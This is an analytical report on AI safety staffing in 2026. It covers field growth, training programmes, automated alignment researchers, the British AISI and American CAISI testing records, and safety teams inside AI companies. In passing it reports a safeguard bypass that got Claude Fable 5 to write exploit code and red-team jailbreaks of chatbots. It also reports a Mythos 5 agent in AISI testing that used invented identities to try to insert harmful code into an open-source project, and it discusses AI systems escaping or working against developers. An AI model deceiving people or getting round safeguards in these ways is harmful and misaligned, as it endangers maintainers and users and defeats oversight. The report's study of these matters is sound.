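The average also doesn't show how safety staff are spread across companies. Glass.ai's looser count of 373 safety staff comes to 3.4% of the workforce at four leading companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives reported figures of about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. With numbers that uneven, a list could show 80% coverage overall and almost none at the company making the decision. 80,000 Hours says the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both staff and funding. More companies and products mean more posts to cover, and a list that grew from 40 posts to 60 would need 24 hires a year instead of 16 to stay at 80% coverage.

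The best placement figures come from MATS, the research training programme. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years. About 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups, including the evaluator Apollo Research. MATS published these figures itself, in an advertisement for applicants, and other programmes probably do worse because MATS is selective.

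"Working in AI safety" is also much broader than holding a post. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey quoted by a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, found that 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The independent researchers may do excellent work, but they are outside the organisations that make the decisions in question, so more than a third of the combined 78% adds nothing to coverage.

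The survey's figure of 1.4% for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, is also hard to interpret. Of three alumni who chose this category, two were working on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was helping to start companies meant to improve safety. Someone on a pretraining team may be more likely to hear about a dangerous training run than most people with "safety" in their title.

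There seems to be no published average for how long people stay in safety posts, so the 24 months in the model is a guess. The MATS figures don't help, because someone who moves from a government institute to a company stays in the field but leaves a post empty. The model also treats departures as random, but people sometimes leave because of the decisions they were there to influence. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, several researchers have left AI companies in protest, including Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 after raising concerns about its defence agreements. If one bad decision drives out several people at once, coverage will be lowest just afterwards, when the next decision may be due.

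### What a survey of careers can tell a funder

The main evidence that field-building changes who enters the field is a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving. The team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their career paths, without offering a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation the team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (82 people), followed by 80,000 Hours (66) and effective altruism conferences (38).

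Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* states the survey's main biases. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and people answering their funder's questions may have had its programmes in mind. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, so the ranking is little use for choosing among programmes in 2026. Only six people named MATS, for example, which was very new at the time. The survey also left out people who met the same influences and went elsewhere, and respondents who named something as one of four influences did not necessarily mean that they would have done something else without it.

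Still, 60% is high, and since respondents gave their answers unprompted, it would take a lot of bias to explain all of it. It is reasonable to conclude that recruiting changes careers. But the survey doesn't show that anyone reached a post where a decision was made, that the decision improved, or that risk fell. A funder who treats it as evidence for the staffing claim has left out the last two factors in the multiplication above.

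### When to grow the field and when to use it

Growing the field is worth more when there is longer to benefit from it. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that people should put growth, training and choosing a direction first, and leave most direct work until later. His reason was what he called nearsightedness: far in advance, nobody can tell which danger will matter most or how to tackle it. Specific research done early might therefore be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord allowed for exceptions, such as research whose stages must be done in order, because extra people can't do all the stages at once.

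That advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord took this range from a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building the movement towards specialist work. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so Ord's reasoning supports making that shift now. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because people can study systems much closer to the ones they worry about.

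Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, thought there was a case for more direct work even then, because nobody knew the date. If AI came late, many other people would have time to work on its risks. If it came early, only those already there could do so, and each would account for a larger share of the effort. His model assumes that for a problem of unknown difficulty, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so an extra unit of work is worth less in proportion to that total. The value of work aimed at early AI, relative to late AI, is then:

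(chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (usefulness of today's work for early ÷ for late) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

"Early" meant within 20 years, and "late" meant the 50 years after that. The median guesses of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. This made work on early AI about three times as valuable as work on late AI, although early AI seemed only about a fifth as likely. In a second version of the model, where work done now attracts more work later, the guesses made work on late AI about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two, and warned that switching from one colleague's guesses to another's could reverse the answer.

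The structure of Cotton-Barratt's model applies to staffing even if its numbers don't. If the field keeps growing by 40% a year, nearly four times as many people will be available for a critical moment in 2031 as for one in 2027, so on this model one extra trained person matters nearly four times as much in 2027. The 2027 moment would deserve priority even if it were only half as likely as the 2031 one.

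A field can also outgrow the need for recruiting. Cotton-Barratt's other 2015 paper, *How valuable is movement growth?*, concludes that young movements should choose activities largely for their effect on growth, while direct work is usually better in fairly mature ones. In a later foreword, Cotton-Barratt (2017) added that some problems may need only a small community of the people best placed to contribute, because others make it harder for them to coordinate. Staffing 40 posts looks like that kind of problem, unlike changing public opinion.

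Someone who begins 12 months of training in December 2026 and then takes six months to be hired starts work in mid-2028. If they stay for 24 months, they are in place until mid-2030. This helps if the AI Futures forecast turns out to be too early, or if governments slow development down, but it doesn't help with critical moments in 2027.

Many people can't begin in December anyway. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), programmes take people once or twice a year, and by October many of the coming winter's intakes had already closed. Someone who instead joined a 12-week programme in June 2027, similar to MATS's summer 2026 session, and then spent six months finding a job would start work in early 2028. Some graduates take a second fellowship before they find a post, which adds several months.

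For 2027, employers have to draw on people who are already good at similar work. The same map lists several new programmes for such people: a residency at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, a paid fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals, and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. A security engineer with 15 years' experience may need only a few months to learn what is different about AI systems, while a new graduate would also have to gain the security experience.

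Donors face a similar choice about when to spend money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, was written with the prospect of AI within ten years in mind and argues that funders should probably be spending more now. For staffing, extra money can be used most quickly on overlapping handovers and on pay that keeps good people in their jobs, since neither has to wait for a new class to graduate.

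### Whether AI systems will make newcomers redundant

Bergal argued that recruiting is worthwhile even on short timelines because newcomers can become useful within a year. She conceded that short timelines were more of a problem for programmes aimed at high-school students, though another participant replied that even some of those students become useful that quickly. If Bergal is right, some people who start in December 2026 will be useful before the end of 2027, even if they don't yet hold a post.

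The commenter on her post who thought half of the next year's entrants might never catch up with AI systems expected AI that could surpass human experts in 2028. This commenter would already put less money into the earliest stages of recruiting. Others replied that newcomers use AI systems too and learn faster with them. The commenter agreed, but thought that anyone without a minimum of background would soon be managing a group of AI agents, a job that another agent could do.

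Results from August 2026 support the objection as it applies to research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. It then used the score to choose its next attempt, and continued for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably less capable. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on a separate test that the agents had not been optimising for.

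Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, and the researchers were paid $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

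The comparison favored the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't see a score and try again. But being able to make 150 attempts easily is a real advantage. And the humans in the study already had an average of 2.5 years of experience, which someone who starts in December 2026 wouldn't reach until mid-2029. For work of this kind, training more people to compete with the agents makes little sense.

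*Automated Alignment Researchers*, a study Anthropic published in April, points to the same conclusion. Nine AI agents worked in parallel on a training problem where a score of 1.0 meant doing as well as if the correct answers had been available. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

AI could eventually do far more research than humans do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million after allowing for error, if AI matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's systems. Even the low figure is about 1,800 times the size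 of the whole safety field in 2025, so if it proves right, a few thousand more human researchers will add almost nothing to the total.

All of this concerns research that someone can score. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests partly because people can miss an automated researcher's mistakes when its work is hard to check. They suggest that humans choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and humans refine the methods the agents find. The agents also produced far more methods than people could check by repeating each experiment, so each agent had to write a short paper before seeing its result. More automated research therefore gives people more work to judge, often in less time.

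The founders of Sampura Research, a new nonprofit, are betting that people will still be useful for this kind of checking. NDTV Profit reports that they have raised $6.5 million to build a "judge" that combines AI with people and might, for example, ask a person when the AI is unsure. They plan to rank it against judges that are purely human or purely AI. The comparison should give better evidence than anyone has now about which kinds of checking still need a trained person.

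Posts are also harder to automate than research because the decision at a critical moment is often whether to trust an AI system, and a company can't settle that by asking the same system or a close copy of it. A chief executive can ignore an AI's advice without consequences, but a person who is ignored can refuse to sign, go to the board or resign in public. Companies may still hand some of these decisions to AI, and then the posts will matter less. Until then, the objection mainly weakens the case for training people for routine research. The commenter who raised it agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications.

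Bergal's answer is therefore good enough for only some newcomers. A year is enough to learn to check an automated researcher's work or to brief an official on a test result, and both skills will probably still be scarce in 2028. But a year isn't enough to become someone whose objection stops a release. The programmes train most fellows for research, the work that AI systems are taking over fastest.

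## Government posts: the United States and Britain in 2026

The British AISI and the American CAISI do much the same job. Companies give them AI models, often before release. Their staff test whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and whether the safeguards hold. In 2026 they worked on several of the same models within weeks of each other. AISI had close ties to ministers, while CAISI had little influence on decision-makers. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a trial of the staffing claim in government.

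### Staff, money and powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI at more than three times CAISI's size, so CAISI probably has about 30 people. The 2025 count of the field found 10 safety staff at CAISI, perhaps because it used a narrower definition or because CAISI has grown since. Despite its size, CAISI has a reputation for having some of the best technical people in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

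Published comparisons of the two budgets differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. They differ because Transformer counts a loan that the Associated Press leaves out. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a federal technology fund has lent it another $10 million, spread over two years. Transformer adds half of the loan to get $15 million for this year. Both ratios therefore imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year (eight times $10 million or six times $15 million). The £360 million (about $480 million) in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express can't be an annual figure, because at that rate it would last five to six years.

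Neither Britain's AISI nor the US CAISI can match what AI companies pay. AISI staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some of them call a tour of duty. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. CAISI can, in principle, hire quickly. A job notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, uses direct-hire authority, which lets managers skip the usual ranking of applicants. The appointment can run for up to four years without a new competition. But new staff may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest.

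Neither CAISI nor AISI has the legal power to stop a release or make a company hand over a model. Both rely on voluntary agreements, and AISI doesn't learn how companies train their leading models. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, and nobody in the federal government or the companies has to follow its advice. Its parent, the Commerce Department, does have power over the companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain activities. Britain has no leading AI developer of its own to regulate.

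### The American record

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Either way, CAISI lost a director who had worked at two leading AI companies, less than two months before the government had to judge one of their models. His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Donald Trump's first term.

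In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August Congress began asking why.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying flaws in software and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the safeguards on Thursday, June 11. On Friday night Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred all foreign nationals, including those living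 in the United States, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), he cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Officials who spoke to Axios talked at least as much about Anthropic's attitude. They had already threatened the company with export controls over a foreign firm's access to an earlier Mythos model, and they thought it had dismissed Amazon's report. Anthropic's side denied refusing to fix the problem and said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

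CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the testing and briefing had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the safety field and might welcome a story about ignored experts. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, with Lutnick discussing access to advanced models at the G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

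The government needed to know whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic's own tests suggested that it didn't, because every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, so officials were right not to take its word for it. But CAISI had the staff to check the claim and could probably have done so in a few days. There is no public sign that anyone asked CAISI to check before the order went out.

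CAISI played a part in ending the controls after 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as having worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Bessent and Wiles were also pressing Lutnick's department to restore access, so it is hard to know how much the tests mattered. They may at least have given officials a respectable reason to back down.

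The next restriction followed within two weeks of the first. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the company made the change in consultation with the White House offices for science policy and cyber security. Transformer again found that CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision. OpenAI later released the model broadly, although Forkast pointed out that AISI's findings suggested GPT-5.6's safeguards might have more serious holes than Fable 5's. If so, the government treated Fable 5 more harshly even though its safeguards had the less serious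 holes.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, he said there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" and called the approval system "almost vibes-based". His complaint about hiring is less convincing than the one about approvals, because the government already employed suitable experts at CAISI. It was also losing some elsewhere. Sacks had stepped back, his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave the White House, and the national cyber director's head of policy was also leaving.

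Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while keeping his own job. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported at the time that a permanent director might be weeks away, but there was still none in early November. The post had a permanent holder for less than half the time between late April and early November.

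The administration meanwhile developed a voluntary framework for releasing advanced models. It reportedly finished the document in early August but kept it private, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Transformer had heard that CAISI would play a crucial part in the new standards. Because the text isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's view can delay a release or is only recorded.

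In the autumn, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both could happen. The centre's problem in June was its distance from the people making decisions. Reporting directly to the White House might fix that, but doing so informally leaves no record of what the testers reported or who overruled them.

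### The British record

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no active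 defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but that nobody could yet be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Two days later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, used the tests in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, rehearse their response to an attack and sign up for a free government warning service. On April 21 Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited AISI's evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). It told them to assess the risks from such models and act on them under their existing security duties. AISI has no power to give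 orders, but within two weeks of the announcement a regulator was using its work to press companies that have legal duties.

AISI called Mythos "a step up". Kendall and Jarvis described it as "substantially" more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before, while Black called it "incrementally" more capable at exploiting flaws. An operator who read only Black's letter might reasonably have felt less urgency. A tester could prevent this by spending ten minutes checking such letters before they go out, which is a modest but real use for a trained person in government.

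AISI's other main channel of influence is the AI companies. Its red team, which plays the part of an attacker, got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours and reported what it found so that OpenAI could try to fix it. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credit AISI with finding several flaws and CAISI with none. But the document for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, lists cyber evaluations by both bodies. Companies may also credit testers unevenly, so the number of flaws credited to each body is a rough measure of its influence.

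There is some evidence that the fixes make models safer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But companies also improve their safeguards for their own reasons, and AISI still got through every system it tested. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) offers more direct evidence, reporting that findings from earlier tests by government researchers led Anthropic to change its defences.

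Ticong also describes a test that went wrong. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber-testing runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, using invented identities to persuade the person in charge. That person refused, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' safeguards. The testing exposed dangerous behaviour and led Anthropic to pause some outside cyber evaluations and tighten its monitoring, but it also put an outsider at risk.

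AISI's staff have connections that CAISI's lack. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. Adam Beaumont, interim director for part of the year, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties probably helped the findings reach ministers quickly, though no published account explains how they got from the test to the letter. A link to a particular prime minister can also end when that person leaves office, and Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by the autumn.

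AISI therefore changed what ministers and a regulator told businesses, and how some companies repaired their safeguards. That is useful, but there is no public evidence that AISI stopped or delayed a release. Nor has anyone shown that businesses followed the advice in the letters, which mostly recommended precautions the government was already promoting.

In September even AISI's access to models proved insecure. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Three weeks later the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold several new models from British testers until US authorities had examined them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House reversed its position in October after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access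 to new AI models for safety tests*). AISI's staff had the same skills throughout, and they regained access because a minister argued for them. Narayan did not claim that the result was permanent, and warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about that (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### How much the comparison can show

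CAISI's experience in June is strong evidence that employing experts isn't enough. CAISI had tested the model, and its director was in the post and apparently knew the results. On the scale of influence set out earlier, CAISI was "informed", or at best "consulted". The government acted without waiting for it, so twenty more testers would have made no difference that Friday night.

AISI had no legal authority either, so that can't explain why it did better. It could publish its findings, it had colleagues close to ministers and regulators, and it was not losing its directors to political quarrels. I expect those advantages to matter most while a government is undecided, and perhaps much less once a minister has made a decision.

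AISI has not faced that test. Any minister could easily sign a letter urging companies to update their software, whereas CAISI would have had to persuade a cabinet secretary, within about a day, to delay an order on behalf of a company the administration disliked. The US government also acted much more drastically than Britain's, forcing two leading models off the market. Anyone who thinks Fable 5 was dangerous could argue that American politicians acted well without listening to their experts, and that Britain's well-connected experts had no comparable decision to shape.

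The two bodies differ in too many other ways to say which difference mattered. AISI has several times the staff and money. The companies are American, so US politicians face more political risk and more lobbying when they make decisions about them. A British prime minister created AISI and his successors kept it, whereas the Trump administration inherited CAISI from Joe Biden and changed its purpose. Much of what is known about the June decision also comes from anonymous officials with grudges.

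It isn't clear that keeping Burns would have helped. He might have seen at once whether Amazon's finding mattered, and known whom to call at Anthropic. But Lutnick might have distrusted anything he said about his former employer. That is at least as likely, and the same distrust could limit how much other trained people can help when they move into government.

### The capture objection

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. Most people who understand advanced AI models have worked at the companies that build them, or hope to. They may own shares, have friends there, or think that what is good for the company is good for safety. A related objection is that one group of donors gains influence nobody voted for if it trains and pays people who share its view of AI risk and helps them into government.

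The second objection led to a public dispute in October 2023. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid fellows to work on AI in congressional offices. Critics argued that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that suited leading companies with ties to the funder. Horizon replied that it did not push a policy agenda and that the fellows worked for the offices that took them on.

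The reply covers what fellows are told but not how they are selected. A programme does not need to tell fellows what to think if it mainly attracts people who already agree with its funder. A member of Congress can still ignore a fellow, ask someone else or end the placement, which limits the fellow's influence. That influence is more worrying when most of the people who could give a second opinion came through the same programmes, as could easily happen in a field this small.

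AISI's record on industry ties is fairly reassuring. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's, and it reported the misbehaviour of Mythos 5. A body captured by industry would probably have been less critical. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't see what it chose to leave out.

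The more serious danger for AISI is that it depends on companies to let it see their models, and could lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. The government also wants good relations with the same companies. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that in February 2025 the technology secretary announced AISI's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" together with a partnership between Britain and Anthropic. Hiring only people who have never worked in the industry would not reduce either pressure.

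Industry would still influence government decisions if its people were kept out of government posts. Jassy reached the treasury secretary without holding one, and officials then had to choose between Amazon's account of the bypass and Anthropic's. Someone who could test both claims would have made them less dependent on either company. This seems to me the best reply to the capture objection, at least for posts whose holders test and advise. It works less well for a post with the power to approve or block a product, where a candidate's financial interest in the company or likely return to it is a good reason to choose someone else.

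Planners can answer much of the objection with ordinary rules. Staff can sell their shares and stay out of decisions about recent employers. CAISI's job notice already requires a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Programmes that pay for placements can publish who funds them and where their people go.

### Making removal less likely

A law is the most obvious protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the House science committee passed unanimously in June, would write CAISI and its duties into law and raise its budget, which was still $10 million in November, to $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. A broader draft bill, the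 Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license independent auditors of AI companies.

A statute would make it harder to abolish CAISI or quietly drop its work, but it would not by itself protect the director. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, held a post that requires Senate confirmation, and his office had far more say over AI than CAISI did. He still lost the job on November 19, after a week of computer outages at Microsoft, banks and air traffic control. RedState's *Resigned or Fired?* (2026), from a conservative site, collects conflicting accounts of whether he resigned. A fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons, would protect a director better, though courts may not let Congress limit a president in this way. Even then, officials could exclude a director they dislike from meetings. A legal duty to obtain CAISI's written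 assessment before restricting or approving a model would address that more directly, and it could allow an exception of a few days for emergencies.

Varying appointees' backgrounds is easier than passing laws. Burns was vulnerable because his last employer was the company the administration was fighting. Planners can't foresee every dispute, but they can avoid drawing the director and all the senior testers from one company or one party's network. A director from an intelligence agency or a national laboratory, with former company researchers on the team, would probably survive more changes in political mood. Beaumont's background fits that pattern, but it is no guarantee, since Fall's more or less did too and he was gone in three months.

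Every director also needs a deputy who has read the same test results, knows the same officials and can take over the same day. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has little time for a model that a company is about to release. The deputy should have a different background from the director, so that one accusation doesn't disqualify both. Staggered hiring helps below them, because a team mostly in its trial year is easy to empty without firing anyone.

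A testing body also needs to take care over its contacts in government. In June the influential officials were at the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House. By late November Cairncross had left and Stephen Miller had replaced Wiles as chief of staff. A testing body whose influence depends on one friendly official will lose it when that official leaves. Regularly briefing career staff in several departments takes more effort, but the resulting contacts last longer.

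Publishing findings before anyone has a reason to suppress them also helps. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week, after which ministers could not easily claim ignorance of them. CAISI could agree in advance with companies and Congress on a date by which it will release at least a summary of each test. It already has an agreement to share research and testing with AISI, so the British government could also hold a copy of the results, subject to secrecy rules. These measures would not have kept Burns in his job, but they would have made his removal less useful to anyone who mainly wanted to suppress the tests.

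## Safety staff inside AI companies

Government testers see what a company chooses to show them. The company's own safety staff see more, and sooner, but they depend on the company for their jobs and computers. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, argued that a handful of them would be worth having even at a company that barely listens to them.

Most safety planning assumes a careful developer with a comfortable lead, one that might insist on a chance below 1% that its AI systems escape in their first year of use. Shlegeris expects competition to make that level of caution rare, so he asks what could still be done at a company that is rushing. In his scenario, ten employees take seriously the possibility that the company's own AI systems will work against it. The company's leaders don't, though they occasionally mention AI risk.

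The ten safety staff have little standing, but Shlegeris imagines a start-up where people who want something done mostly just do it. The ten therefore have some freedom, as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures must use little computing power, because they might get about 3% of the company's total. The measures must also not burden anyone else, because colleagues will undo anything that slows them down. Complicated work is fine if the team handles it all itself.

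Within those limits, the ten can collect evidence of danger, put safeguards in place, and research how to build AI that people can more safely rely on. Shlegeris thinks this could reduce the risk substantially. Far more people who worry about the risk will be outside the company than inside it, so outsiders should prepare research that the ten can use at once. If the careless company has a clear lead, its more responsible rivals should perhaps also prepare such research, even if that means doing less work on their own systems. If several companies are about equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research for the public good to people elsewhere.

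Ten is a realistic number of safety staff for an AI company. The 2025 count of the field found 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, and Olson's column put xAI's safety staff at two or three.

Shlegeris's argument supports the staffing claim less than it seems to, because the ten reduce risk by doing work that nobody minds, not by changing leaders' decisions. An employee who tells a chief executive not to release a model breaks the second limit.

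### What the critics disputed

A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost all useful work affects other people's work, and that even finding out what another team is doing means bothering its members. Another critic added that people in a fast-moving company treat a system that barely works as finished and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer them something in return for the risk of breaking it.

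The answer was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI the company uses internally. The first critic then conceded that checking records of internal use after the fact would cause little trouble, especially if the checks also gave the company information it wanted. A safety team could settle much of this dispute by listing every change it proposes, noting whose work each one affects, and seeing which changes are still in place six months later.

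Participants also disagreed about the 3% figure. Ten people are 1% of about 1,000 researchers. The participant who had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher thought managers would find many of the team's requests reasonable for other purposes too. The critic with Google experience started from 1% and went down to 0.3%, because safety teams usually need less computing power than teams that make models more capable, and their work is probably worth less to the company.

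A second critic pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by a fixed date, spread over four years. If divided evenly, that is 5% of a fixed amount each year, so 3% of the company's current computing power is more once the total has grown by over two-thirds. Companies could end this dispute by publishing the share their safety teams get. This dispute matters less than the others, though, because the critic who proposed 0.3% thought a team could do useful work with that.

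Who the ten are probably matters more. The critics thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something but ten typical safety researchers would not. The reply conceded that at least some of them would need a political skill that is unusual among safety people. This is hard to test by comparing companies, because there are few of them and they differ in many ways. An employer can still ask a candidate to describe a time when they got another team to change its plans, and then check the account with someone on that team.

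People also disagreed about why the ten might not learn what they need to know. One commenter feared that a company would deliberately keep its teams apart, so that the ten would have to ask someone on each team to check things for them. The commenter added that leaders might even use AI to run a secret project with a tiny trusted group. The critic with Google experience thought that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless someone works at it, and offered to bet that most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree, which a survey could settle. The cause matters because a safety team can deal with ordinary disorder by joining more meetings and mailing lists, but can do little about leaders who want to keep it out.

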